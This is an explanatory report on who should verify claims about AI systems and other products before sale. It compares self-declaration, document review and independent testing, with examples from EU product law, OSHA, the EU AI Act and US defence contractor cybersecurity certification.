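# Who Should Check Claims About AI Systems Before They Are Shown or Bought

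## What is being claimed, and who can check it

In February 2026, a professor at Galgotias University told India's state broadcaster that the university had developed the robot dog on its stand at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Internet users soon recognised it as a Unitree Go2, which its Chinese maker sells from $1,600, and officials ordered the university to take down the stand (Roy, 2026, *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display*). It seems nobody had checked the claim before the show opened.

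Companies, laboratories and universities make claims about AI systems at exhibitions, in bids for contracts, in advertisements and in the safety reports that come with new models. People who hear these claims can trust them, read the evidence behind them or have someone test the system. Makers and buyers of toys, lifts and electrical goods faced the same choice long before AI. The practice that developed in response is called conformity assessment, which means any procedure for showing that a product meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the field's standard vocabulary and covers claims as well as products, services and people.

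### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement of what a system can do, such as complete a task or reach a certain accuracy rate. For example, Evolv, an American company, sold AI scanners to schools by claiming that they detect weapons.

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a named harm, or that a safeguard works. For example, the software company IntelliVision allegedly told customers that its face recognition was free of racial and gender bias (described in *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*, by the law firm Akin Gump).

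A provenance claim is about who built a system and from what parts. Such claims need to be separated from other kinds because checking them takes different evidence. The Go2 robot dog, for example, would have passed any test of walking, but a checker would have needed the label, the invoice or the design records to establish who made it.

Safety claims are especially hard to check because they are claims that something will not happen. If a system does no harm in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and even this limit holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

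### Making a claim checkable

Nobody can confirm or refute the claim that a scanner "detects weapons", because even a scanner that sounded its alarm at every visitor would detect every weapon. To make the claim checkable, whoever makes it has to specify the task, the objects and people it covers, the conditions of use, the measure, and the threshold for success.

Metal detectors show how far one can take this. Paulter (2003), in *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection*, set out an American standard, and others have since been added. The task is to sound an alarm when metal passes through the gate. For the middle of three size classes, the population is knives with blades longer than 7.5 cm, and the tester uses encased replicas of them. The replica crosses the gate at one metre per second in nine positions, from ankle height to the top of the head,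 spaced to fit an average man's body. The alarm must sound at every position and in every permitted orientation. The tester then repeats the pass that gave the weakest signal fifty times, and the detector must catch all fifty. Finally, the tester passes harmless objects through the gate, and the detector must stay silent in at least 20 of 25 passes. Nobody may readjust the detector between the two tests, so its sensitivity can't be turned up for knives and down for harmless objects.

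A detector can catch fifty passes out of fifty and still be imperfect, although the standard equates that result with a detection probability of 100%. A detector that catches 95% of such passes would still catch fifty in a row about 8 times in 100 (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). A bad detector is unlikely to meet this threshold, and a buyer can calculate how unlikely, which isn't possible with the slogan.

The rule about readjustment matters because making a scanner more sensitive also causes more false alarms. In 2022 a seven-inch knife went through an Evolv scanner at a school and a stabbing followed, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. At that rate, a school that admits 1,000 unarmed pupils in a morning has 500 bags to search. A detection rate is therefore of little use to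 a buyer without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. A buyer could easily have taken a two-word claim to cover everything that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) listed separately in its proposed settlement with Evolv. The settlement would bar the company from misrepresenting weapon detection, the ability to ignore harmless belongings, accuracy and false-alarm rates compared with metal detectors, screening speed, labour costs or the results of any testing.

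Some claims are harder to check because they concern something that cannot be measured directly. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook, from a construct, which can only be tested indirectly, such as mathematical reasoning. In their example, a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That is reasonable evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which includes common sense and adaptability that olympiad problems barely test. The wider the gap between what was measured and what is claimed, the more evidence the claim needs. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that reading any score on a benchmark,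 a fixed set of test tasks, as capability is an inference, because it requires some theory of what being capable means.

The pass mark should also be set before the test where feasible, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends. A seller who sets it after seeing the score can choose one that the system meets. No single accuracy figure suits every system, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad the errors are, who bears them and whether anyone can undo them.

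### The parties and the checks

People who work in conformity assessment classify checkers by their relation to the product. The first party is the maker, the second party is the buyer or user, and the third party is a body independent of both. ISO's definition of the first party also includes investors in the product, people who promote it, and outside consultants who act for the maker and under its control. The second party includes consumer groups, government purchasing offices and regulators who protect consumers. Third parties have no stake in the sale, though they do have a financial interest in the assessment itself, according to a slide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

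There are three kinds of check:

- Self-declaration: the maker states, on its own responsibility, that the claim is true and keeps the evidence.
- Document review: someone other than the maker examines the maker's evidence without testing the product.
- Independent testing: someone other than the maker tests the product and reports the result.

Who checks and how they check are separate matters. A buyer can read the maker's papers or run a trial, and so can a third party. A maker can also pay an outside laboratory for tests and then sign the declaration itself, as *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, describes (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from the European standards committee CEN, requires standards writers to word product requirements so that the maker, the buyer or a third party could assess them. Product-safety law has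 its own rules for choosing among the checks, based largely on how much harm a faulty product could do.

This report also uses four other terms. The technical file is the set of design documents and test records that a maker must keep and show on request. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product meets stated requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. In market surveillance, authorities check products already on sale.

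### One claim, checked three ways

Suppose a company says that its AI scanner finds 95% of knives. The company, the scanner and all the numbers that follow are invented.

Under self-declaration, the company relies on its own trial. Its staff walked through the scanner 200 times with a knife, and the alarm sounded 190 times. An engineer compares the result with the claim, and a manager signs a one-page declaration backed by a technical file. Where a false declaration carries a penalty, the buyer gets some assurance from the fact that the company has signed for the figure. But the buyer still doesn't know what kinds of knives were used, who carried them, or how often the alarm sounded for no reason. Even taken at face value, 190 out of 200 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

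Now a school district asks an engineer to review the file. She reads the test plan, the log of passes and the scanner's settings, then recalculates and confirms the 190 detections. But 150 of the passes used the same long kitchen knife, which the scanner caught every time, and the other 50 used small folding knives, of which it caught 40. The 95% is therefore an average of 100% and 80%, weighted by how often each type of knife was used. If nine in ten knives at the school were folding ones, the rate would be 82%. The file also has no passes without a knife, so she can't calculate a false-alarm rate. In her report, she narrows the claim and lists the gaps in the testing.

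ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. She can partly verify the 190, although she has never switched the scanner on. The claim that the scanner will do as well at the school's front door needs validation, and tests with kitchen knives in a company corridor are weak evidence for it. She also cannot tell whether the log is complete, because a company that ran five trials and filed only the best one would hand over the same folder.

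An independent tester buys a scanner through the ordinary channel, so that the company cannot pick a good one for him, and writes down the pass mark before testing. He chooses knives that the company has not seen and recruits volunteers of different heights and builds. NIST researchers working on metal detectors found that a person's build, speed and path can change the alarm signal, according to Security Magazine. The volunteers make 400 passes with a knife and 400 without, all at one setting. The alarm sounds on 340 of the passes with a knife and 60 of those without. His report gives a false-alarm rate of 15% and a detection rate of 85%, with a likely range of 81% to 88%, so the claim of 95% has failed.

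His test still leaves many questions unanswered. If he tested no ceramic knives, he doesn't know how well the scanner detects them. If twenty volunteers made all the passes, the true range is wider than he calculated, because one person's passes resemble each other. He also hasn't tested what happens when a tired guard waves people through, and his result applies only to the software that was on the scanner that week.

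### Why AI strains the scheme

NIST reduces conformity assessment to four questions: how the product should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who says so, and "What about assurances next week?" For a water pipe, the last question is mostly about whether the factory still makes the same pipe. Software can also change after it is installed. According to Computing, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for its scanners in 2023. The school in the stabbing case had changed its scanner's behaviour by turning up the sensitivity. The maker of an AI model that customers use over the internet can replace the model overnight and keep the name. The established remedy, explained in *Conformity Assessment* (2024) from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards institute, is to repeat the assessment at intervals when the thing assessed changes over time. That works if the checks happen more often than the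 changes, and for AI products they often don't. A claim about an AI system should at least name the version and settings tested.

Performance also depends on the setting, even for simpler machines. ASTM's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022) encourages buyers to add requirements from their own operations to the baseline. The performance of AI systems depends on the setting even more. In an outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST points out that models and datasets are hard to break into parts that can be evaluated separately, that organisations embed them in very different technical systems and working routines, and that results often show tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* divides responsibility accordingly. The provider supplies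 evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, and a laboratory result covers only this part. The organisation that deploys the system justifies using it in its own setting and for the decisions involved, and an assessor examines whether the evidence supports that use.

The last difficulty, perhaps the hardest, is that a general-purpose language model has no single job. A metal detector does, so the author of a standard can say what counts as doing it. A language model drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, and its maker has no complete list of what people will ask of it. Claims about the model therefore leave out the task and the population, which any checkable claim must state first. The extreme case is the claim that artificial general intelligence has arrived because a system outperforms a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*,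 a 2026 paper on judging such claims, shows that a system can meet this standard under one way of measuring and fail it under another. It concludes that nobody can publicly settle the matter until someone fixes the definition, the comparison group, the spread of tasks and the rule for passing.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) has each organisation build a test to fit its own goals. A buyer therefore has to specify the use that the maker left out. For example, a hospital could replace "Our model is excellent at medicine", which is too vague to check, with "This version, with these settings, sorts this hospital's referral letters into the right department at least 98 times in 100", which it can test on letters it already has.

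## How product-safety law chooses the level of checking

After a hospital replaces a slogan with a testable requirement, it still has to choose between a declaration, a document review and an independent test. Legislators make the same choice for whole classes of goods, such as table lamps or toys, and usually have to give their reasons.

### The European menu

In the EU, a separate law for each class of product sets the checks that the product must pass before sale. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) gives legislators a menu of procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, so that they don't have to invent a new procedure each time. Most modules involve a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess certain products before sale.

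| Module | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The maker compiles the technical file, controls its own production and signs the declaration. Variants add some outside or accredited in-house tests. |
| B | A notified body examines the design on paper, a specimen or both, and certifies the type. |
| C | The maker declares that its production matches the certified type. |
| D | A notified body approves and audits the maker's quality system for production and final testing. |
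| E | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for final inspection and testing only. |
| F | A notified body examines and tests every product, or a statistical sample. |
| G | A notified body examines and tests one individual product, such as a one-off machine. |
| H | A notified body approves and audits the quality system from design to final testing. A variant adds an examination of the design. |

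Module B covers only the design, so a law that uses it adds another module for production. CECheck's *Conformity assessment modules* lists which phase each letter covers. The letters are at best a rough guide to strictness. Under Module G, the notified body tests the actual item the customer will receive, whereas under Module H it audits the maker's paperwork and factory and may never run a test of its own. A maker who cheats can pass such an audit, as a French maker of breast implants did for years.

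Legislators are supposed to choose a module that suits the type of product and the type and degree of risk, and to avoid modules that would be too burdensome for that risk. Where they require a third party, they should consider the maker's need to choose between having its quality system audited and having its products certified. The maker then picks from the modules the legislator allows. Custom-made goods and small production runs get lighter conditions. Small companies get no general exemption, partly because an exemption could make their products seem second-rate.

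Whichever module applies, the maker must carry out the assessment, because it knows the design and production process better than anyone else. By putting the CE mark on a product, the maker declares that the product meets all the requirements and takes full responsibility for it, even if a notified body has examined the design.

The level of checking also depends on technical standards. EU product laws mostly state the results a product must achieve, such as protection from electric shock, and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under the EU's 2009 toy-safety directive, a toymaker can use module A if it has applied harmonised standards that cover every requirement. If no such standard exists,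 or the toymaker has not followed it, a notified body has to examine the design, because otherwise the toymaker would both choose the test and judge whether its own toy passed.

### Where self-declaration stops

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 sets the level of checking by risk alone. It provides for voluntary certification of digital products and services at three levels of assurance: basic, substantial and high. Article 53, reproduced in Prighter's *Conformity self-assessment*, lets a maker assess its own product only if the product presents a low risk corresponding to "basic". The certification scheme must also allow self-assessment, and the maker must send a copy of its statement of conformity to the national authority and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

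The levels differ in the kind of attacker a product is expected to withstand. "Basic" is meant to cover known, elementary attacks, and a review of the technical documents can be enough. At "substantial", evaluators assume attackers with limited skills and resources, check for publicly known weaknesses and test whether the security functions work. At "high", they assume skilled and well-funded attackers and try to break in themselves. The first scheme under the Act, which the Commission adopted in 2024, covers only the upper two levels, so it does not permit self-assessment.

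In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sorts electronic equipment by how it emits radio waves. A computer monitor emits them only as a by-product, so its maker or importer can test it, keep the records and issue a supplier's declaration. Phones, Wi-Fi routers and most other transmitters need certification, which means that an accredited laboratory tests the device and a private certification body recognised by the FCC reviews the results and approves it. A faulty monitor may disrupt reception in the next room, but a faulty transmitter can block other people's signals over a much wider area, and its owner may not notice. In 2022 the FCC barred companies on its list of national-security threats from using declarations, even for products such as monitors.

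In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead in the paint. The US Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Anyone who makes or imports a product designed mainly for children of 12 or younger must have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted, and can certify the product only on the basis of those tests. For adult goods under a safety rule, the maker can generally certify based on its own testing programme. Whether the same paint on the same piece of wood needs an outside test can therefore depend on whether the product is designed mainly for children.

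The rules for children's products also show how finely regulators can adjust a testing requirement. A maker must repeat the outside test at least once a year, but only every two years if it follows a production testing plan and every three if it runs its own accredited laboratory. Any material change to the design, process or parts requires a new test. Materials that practically never contain lead above the limit, such as untreated wood, need no lead test.

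### When Europe asked America to accept declarations

European and American officials once argued publicly over these choices. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most electrical equipment that employers use to be certified by an approved independent laboratory. A company that sells the same equipment in Europe can usually sign its own declaration that the equipment complies. In 2008 the European Commission formally asked OSHA to accept such declarations too. OSHA put 45 questions to the public, received 74 comments and refused. It explained why in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010).

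In the American system, a laboratory must show that it is competent to test the product and independent of the product's makers and sellers. After testing a prototype and certifying the product, the laboratory inspects every factory that makes it, typically two to four times a year. OSHA audits each laboratory annually. A laboratory can accept the maker's own tests if it has qualified the maker to run them.

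The Commission argued that these products were low-risk, that electrocutions had become rare in Europe, and that most accidents came from live wires and neglect. It added that product-liability law and inspections by national authorities kept makers honest. But American law allowed OSHA to switch to declarations only if it found, on substantial evidence, that they would give workers "a high degree" of protection. The burden of proof was therefore on the supporters of declarations rather than the laboratories.

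Commenters agreed that no data from the United States or the EU separated the safety record of equipment with outside approval from that of equipment without it. OSHA made a crude comparison for 2005, counting equipment-related electrical injuries that kept people off work for about three days or more. It found 0.46 per 100,000 workers in the United States and 0.87 in the EU. OSHA admitted that the two sets of figures used different categories and reporting methods and that neither isolated faulty products. It took the figures as a reason for caution, and they support little more than that, since differences in definition alone might account for the gap.

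Some of the industry's evidence covered fewer products than it seemed to. Hewlett-Packard pointed out that a government website listed no recall of a desktop computer, workstation or server since 1990. OSHA counted 60 recalls of laptops, printers, monitors and similar equipment between 2003 and March 2009. A desktop computer was recalled shortly after the comment period closed.

With no usable statistics, OSHA compared how the two systems work. Its main objection was that European authorities check only a few products, and only after they go on sale. Those authorities' own surveys had found many unsafe lamps and extension leads. A maker that certifies its own products has a financial interest in the result, nobody has checked that it can test competently, and nobody regularly visits the factory to see whether production still matches the design. The Commission had mentioned that the only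 electrical product to kill anyone in the EU in ten years was a steam iron that a third party had tested and the maker had then altered during production. This case doesn't fully support either side, because the outside test didn't prevent the death but regular factory inspections might have.

The two sides also disagreed about what a failed test means. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the approved laboratories, reported that 16% of information technology equipment, 31% of appliances and 45% of lighting failed when it first tested them. UL took these rates as a sign of what would reach shops without its testing. The Commission replied that makers send in prototypes to find faults, and that they would test and correct prototypes under a declaration system too. This is a good objection, since a maker might not have sold a design that failed at the laboratory. But the Commission had no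 data showing that makers would have caught the same faults themselves, and UL, which makes its money from certification, did not explain how it got its figures.

OSHA's last reason for not adopting the EU's system was that it lacked the power to order the recalls and bans on which a declaration system depends, as Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system* reported. An authority without that power has to stop unsafe products before they reach the market. OSHA added that it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe's purposes. The American programme is still running. PRIA, a service that summarises federal notices, lists changes to the laboratories' approvals that took effect in February 2026.

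### What moves the line

All of these regimes consider the severity of harm, but severity alone does not determine the level of checking. Mains electricity can kill, yet the EU accepts a declaration for most equipment that runs on it. The directive that allows this excludes equipment for explosive atmospheres and for radiology.

Whether users can notice a defect also matters. Buyers soon notice a broken toaster and can return it, but parents can't see lead in paint, and the damage to a child may take years to show. This isn't a formal criterion in any of the rules, but it helps explain why toys must be tested for lead in a laboratory while monitors don't need laboratory tests for stray emissions.

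When no test standard exists, Europe requires an outside check, because someone has to judge the maker's own method. But an outside checker also needs something to test against. After the 2008 Act, the American toy rules took effect one at a time, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission published the requirements laboratories had to meet for each.

The level of checking often also depends on the strength of market surveillance. CLASP, a non-profit that works on energy efficiency, advises regulators of household appliances in *Conformity Assessment Supports Compliance at Market Entry*. It recommends declarations of conformity where the risk of non-compliance is low and surveillance is well resourced, and third-party testing where the risk is high or surveillance is weak. A poor country may therefore need more outside testing than a rich one for the same refrigerator. It can have a company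 check shipments at the port of origin, often at the importer's expense. CLASP also writes that third parties typically achieve much higher compliance rates, but it gives no figures.

These laws classify products and rarely companies, so a maker's record has limited effect on the level of checking. The FCC's list of barred companies is an exception, although it is based more on suspicion than on past faults. In systems that rely on laboratories, makers can earn lighter treatment, such as longer gaps between toy tests or permission to run their own tests under a laboratory's supervision.

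Cost comes last in most of the texts, but it affects all of them. A test that costs the same for ten toys as for ten million is a far greater burden for a small workshop, so American law lets registered small-batch toymakers skip some outside tests.

### The choice as a formula

These considerations fit into a line of arithmetic. For each check t that is available, add the cost of the check to the loss that can be expected to slip past it, and pick the check with the lowest total:

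c(t) + p · m(t) · L

Here c(t) is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the claim is false, m(t) is the chance that the check misses a false claim, and L is the loss if a false claim gets through. More severe harm raises L, while watchful users and strong surveillance lower it by shortening the time a faulty product does harm. A good standard lowers m(t), and a maker's good record lowers p.

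Suppose a health authority wants to buy software that picks out urgent referral letters, and the vendor claims that it misses fewer than 1 urgent letter in 100. Based on earlier purchases, the authority estimates a 10% chance that such a claim is false. It also estimates that it would miss 90% of false claims if it relied on the vendor's declaration, and 30% if it used an independent test, which would cost €50,000 more.

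Apart from the small cost of the declaration itself, the expected loss under the declaration is 0.10 × 0.90 × L, or 0.09L. With the test, the expected total is €50,000 + 0.03L. The two are equal when 0.06L is €50,000, so testing is cheaper once L exceeds about €833,000. If a false claim would cost the authority and its patients €300,000, the expected cost is €27,000 with the declaration and €59,000 with the test, so the authority should accept the declaration. If a false claim would cost €3 million, the figures are €270,000 and €140,000, so the authority should test.

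The break-even point depends heavily on p, the chance that a claim is false. It rises to about €4.2 million for an established vendor with a 2% chance and falls to about €278,000 for a newcomer with a 30% chance. It also depends on how many buyers share the test. If ten authorities buy the same software and split the bill, each pays €5,000 and the break-even point for each is about €83,000. This is one reason for product law to require one test per design, before sale, instead of leaving every buyer to commission its own.

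Adding a middle option also changes the answer. Suppose an engineer would review the vendor's file for €15,000 and miss 60% of false claims. The review then costs less than the declaration once L passes €500,000, and the full test costs less than the review only above about €1.17 million. At €833,000, the test and the declaration cost €75,000 each, while the review costs €65,000. An authority that compares only the test and the declaration will therefore choose the test when L is between €833,000 and about €1.17 million, even though the review would cost less.

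The formula leaves out several things that can matter as much as what it includes.

- Deterrence: the formula treats p as fixed, but vendors who expect a test make fewer false claims. If the prospect of testing halved p to 5%, the loss that slips through would be 0.015L instead of 0.03L, and the break-even point would drop to about €667,000.
- Delay: while the software waits for its test, staff go on sorting letters by hand and may miss urgent ones themselves.
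- True claims wrongly rejected: if the test fails 5% of good products, and losing a good product costs the authority €200,000, this adds €9,000 to the price of testing (0.90 × 0.05 × €200,000) and lifts the break-even point to about €983,000.

The formula also adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. A maker pays for the test, while a patient or a passer-by may suffer the loss. If the maker alone decided, it would weigh the €50,000 only against the part of L it bears through lawsuits and lost sales, and would test too seldom. This is much of the case for having the law decide how much testing is required.

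No one knows p or m with much confidence. OSHA asked for evidence on ordinary electrical goods in 2005 and again in 2008 and got no sound figures. It is more useful to solve the formula for the smallest loss that would justify testing, then ask whether a loss that large is plausible.

### How the EU applied the scheme to AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extended this approach to AI. Apart from bans, its strictest requirements apply to two groups of high-risk systems. Those under Annex I are AI systems used as safety components in products that need outside assessment under existing safety law, such as lifts and many medical devices, or AI systems that are themselves such products. Those under Annex III are systems for sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice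 and elections. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among other things.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess themselves in seven of the eight Annex III areas, all except biometrics, and no outsider examines the system before sale. The Act calls this internal control, and it closely resembles module A. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation.

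Biometric systems get closer checking. They include remote identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if no standards exist and the Commission has issued no specifications in their place. The notified body assesses the quality system and the technical documentation, and it can run its own tests if it finds the provider's inadequate. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

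This is the same rule that applies to toys. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The other standards are still in preparation. If the rules applied today, providers of biometric systems would have to use a notified body. Once the standards are complete, outside assessment of most of these systems will become optional, so finishing the standards will, oddly, reduce outside checking.

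AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, clarified that makers don't need a notified body just because their product contains high-risk AI. If product law lets a maker assess its own product because it has applied harmonised standards, the maker can still do so, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment also moved machinery out of this scheme, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the separate machinery law.

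The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some of the outside assessments that the Act requires before sale. These cover certain high-risk systems that are built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or that are built into very large online platforms or search engines. Notified bodies will carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf.

A system that already has a certificate or declaration needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. But if the system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception helps with products that change every week, as long as the provider can describe the changes in advance.

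None of these duties applies yet. The amendments moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

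In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that a third party, rather than the provider, should generally assess high-risk AI before sale. Most of the factors in older product law support this view. A system that wrongly rejects loan or job applicants can do serious harm, and the applicants rarely find out why they were turned down. Most standards are missing, and many countries lacked the authorities meant to monitor the market. Lawmakers also reserved self-assessment for low risks in the Cybersecurity Act, but made it the normal route in the AI Act for uses they classify as high-risk.

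In the European Commission's *Recital 125*, lawmakers reply that outside assessment matters for systems this complex, but they limit it "at least in an initial phase" because of professional certifiers' current experience and the different nature of the risks. A body that can test whether a lift will fall has no established test for unfairness in hiring. Under the formula, a bad checker is hardly worth paying for. If an inexperienced notified body missed 80% of false claims instead of 30%, the break-even loss in the invented example would rise from €833,000 to €5 million.

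The argument that certifiers lack capacity answers the critics for now, but it weakens as certifiers gain experience, and they will gain little from systems they never assess. It is also hard to reconcile with the Act's approach to biometrics, which relies on notified bodies when there is no standard to guide them.

Other critics object to the burden the Act imposes. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. Requiring outside assessment by default would add to that burden, but the underlying requirements would remain even if providers did the checks themselves.

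The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments, but it will have no record of internal control until some time after December 2027.

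## Self-declaration by the maker

When the EU's rules for high-risk AI take effect, most providers will assess their own systems and sign a declaration that the systems comply. Makers of lamps, monitors and toasters have done the same for decades.

### From the test to the signature

A company that wants to sell a table lamp in the EU works out which laws and harmonised standards apply. Its engineers, or a laboratory it hires, then run the tests in those standards. It puts the results in a technical file with the drawings, circuit diagrams and a risk analysis. The company must keep the file for ten years after the lamp goes on sale and show it to the authorities on request.

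The maker then writes a declaration of conformity, usually a single page. It identifies the lamp, gives the maker's name and address, lists the laws and standards the lamp meets, and states that the maker alone is responsible for the declaration. Someone signs it, giving their name and position and the place and date, and the maker puts the CE mark on the lamp. From then on, the maker must keep production to the same design. If the lamp turns out to be unsafe, the maker has to fix, withdraw or recall it and tell the authorities.

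No official sees any of this before the lamp reaches a shop, and shoppers can't tell by looking at the lamp whether anyone ran the tests.

### What gives the signature force

A false declaration can lead to a sales ban, a recall or a fine for the maker. Anyone the lamp injures can also sue. Under EU law, they have to prove that the lamp was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A 2024 directive extends this liability to software, including AI.

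A maker that cared only about money would compare what it saves by signing falsely, S, with the chance of being caught, q, times the cost of being caught, F. Honesty is cheaper when q × F is larger than S. Suppose that making the lamp safe would cost €200,000 and that a recall and fines would cost €2 million. The chance of being caught then has to exceed 10% for honesty to be cheaper. An authority that tests one product in a hundred would catch the maker far less often than that, unless accidents or complaints from competitors led it to the lamp.

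If the seller is a shell company with €50,000 in the bank, F can't exceed €50,000, so even certain detection wouldn't make honesty more profitable. The owner can close the company and open another. Partly for this reason, EU law has since 2021 required many kinds of CE-marked goods to have a responsible company or agent inside the Union. Banned goods also return to sale. In April 2022 the European Commission launched a web crawler to find products still offered online after a ban, according to Intertek (2023), a testing company.

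Most makers also care about their reputation and don't want their products to electrocute anyone, so the arithmetic is too pessimistic for them, though it fits the sellers that inspectors worry about.

### Surveys of self-declared goods

In 2022 the TIC Council, the trade association for testing companies, studied whether consumer electrical products sold in the EU on the maker's declaration alone met the legal safety requirements (Nemko, *Product Compliance in Europe*, 2023). Intertek, a testing company, concluded that the EU market is still full of non-compliant self-declared products and that their number seems to be rising.

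The association's roughly 100 members, including Nemko and Intertek, sell the tests that stricter rules would make compulsory. Anyone can repeat a shock test, so this doesn't make the failures false, but it could affect which products the testers pick and which faults they count. For example, "non-compliant" covers both a lamp with a live metal stand and a lamp whose box lacks the importer's address.

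Comparing self-declared goods with certified ones is even harder, because makers who pay for a certificate the law doesn't require are probably more careful to begin with. If their lamps fail less often, some of the difference comes from that care rather than the certificate.

Official inspections have a different bias. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand use accredited laboratories to re-test electrical goods, and EESS's *2019-2020 Check Testing Report* (2023) shows that they chose which types of equipment to test using incident data, recalls and earlier test results. This is a sensible way to find dangerous products on a small budget, but the results will overstate the failure rate in the market as a whole. The programme covered the highest-risk class of equipment, which needs a certificate before sale, so these regulators evidently think later checks are still needed after certification.

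### American defence contractors

Better evidence comes from the US Department of Defense, whose inspectors checked promises that companies had already made.

The department shares sensitive but unclassified information with its contractors. Since 2016 it has required contractors who hold such information to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. At first a contractor only had to sign the contract to accept the requirements.

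The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) showed that a contractor's self-declaration was weak evidence of security. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out for reasons such as an expired contract or having no controlled unclassified information. The auditors found deficiencies at the nine they assessed, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unfixed known vulnerabilities. Contracting offices had no process for verifying security before awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information. The sample was small and non-random, so it can't give a failure rate for the industry, but the lack of a verification process affected all contractors.

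From late 2020 the department asked contractors for a score, which is 110 for a company that meets every requirement. Each unmet requirement takes off one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is −203. Slides from the department's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020), describe three levels of checking. A self-assessment gives "basic" confidence in the score, a review of documents gives "medium" confidence, and observing the contractor directly gives "high" confidence.

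DIBCAC then assessed 220 contractors over about three years. Its director told README (*Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*) that three-quarters of them had failed to implement the baseline controls and had to agree to a repair plan. Their contracts had required all 110 controls for years. The figure can't show how many contractors lied, because it doesn't separate companies that lacked one control from those that lacked fifty, and README doesn't report how the centre chose the 220.

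### Three levels, and a retreat

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version, from 2020, had five levels and required most contractors to hire an outside assessor. Small companies protested, and in 2021 the department announced a simpler scheme with three levels.

| Level | Information held | Planned check | Check in force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
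| 1 | Routine contract information | Self-assessment every year against 15 requirements | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | Self-assessment or outside assessment, depending on the contract, against 110 requirements | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | Government assessment, with 24 further requirements | Suspended |

According to README, officials estimated in 2021 that about 140,000 companies would fall under level 1, 80,000 under level 2, and 500 under level 3. Half of the level 2 companies would need an outside assessment.

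Self-assessments became compulsory in new contracts from 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were to follow a year later. In March 2026 GAO warned that the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few private assessors. On 13 July the department suspended the outside assessments. Officials cited the cost to small businesses and the shortage of assessors (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

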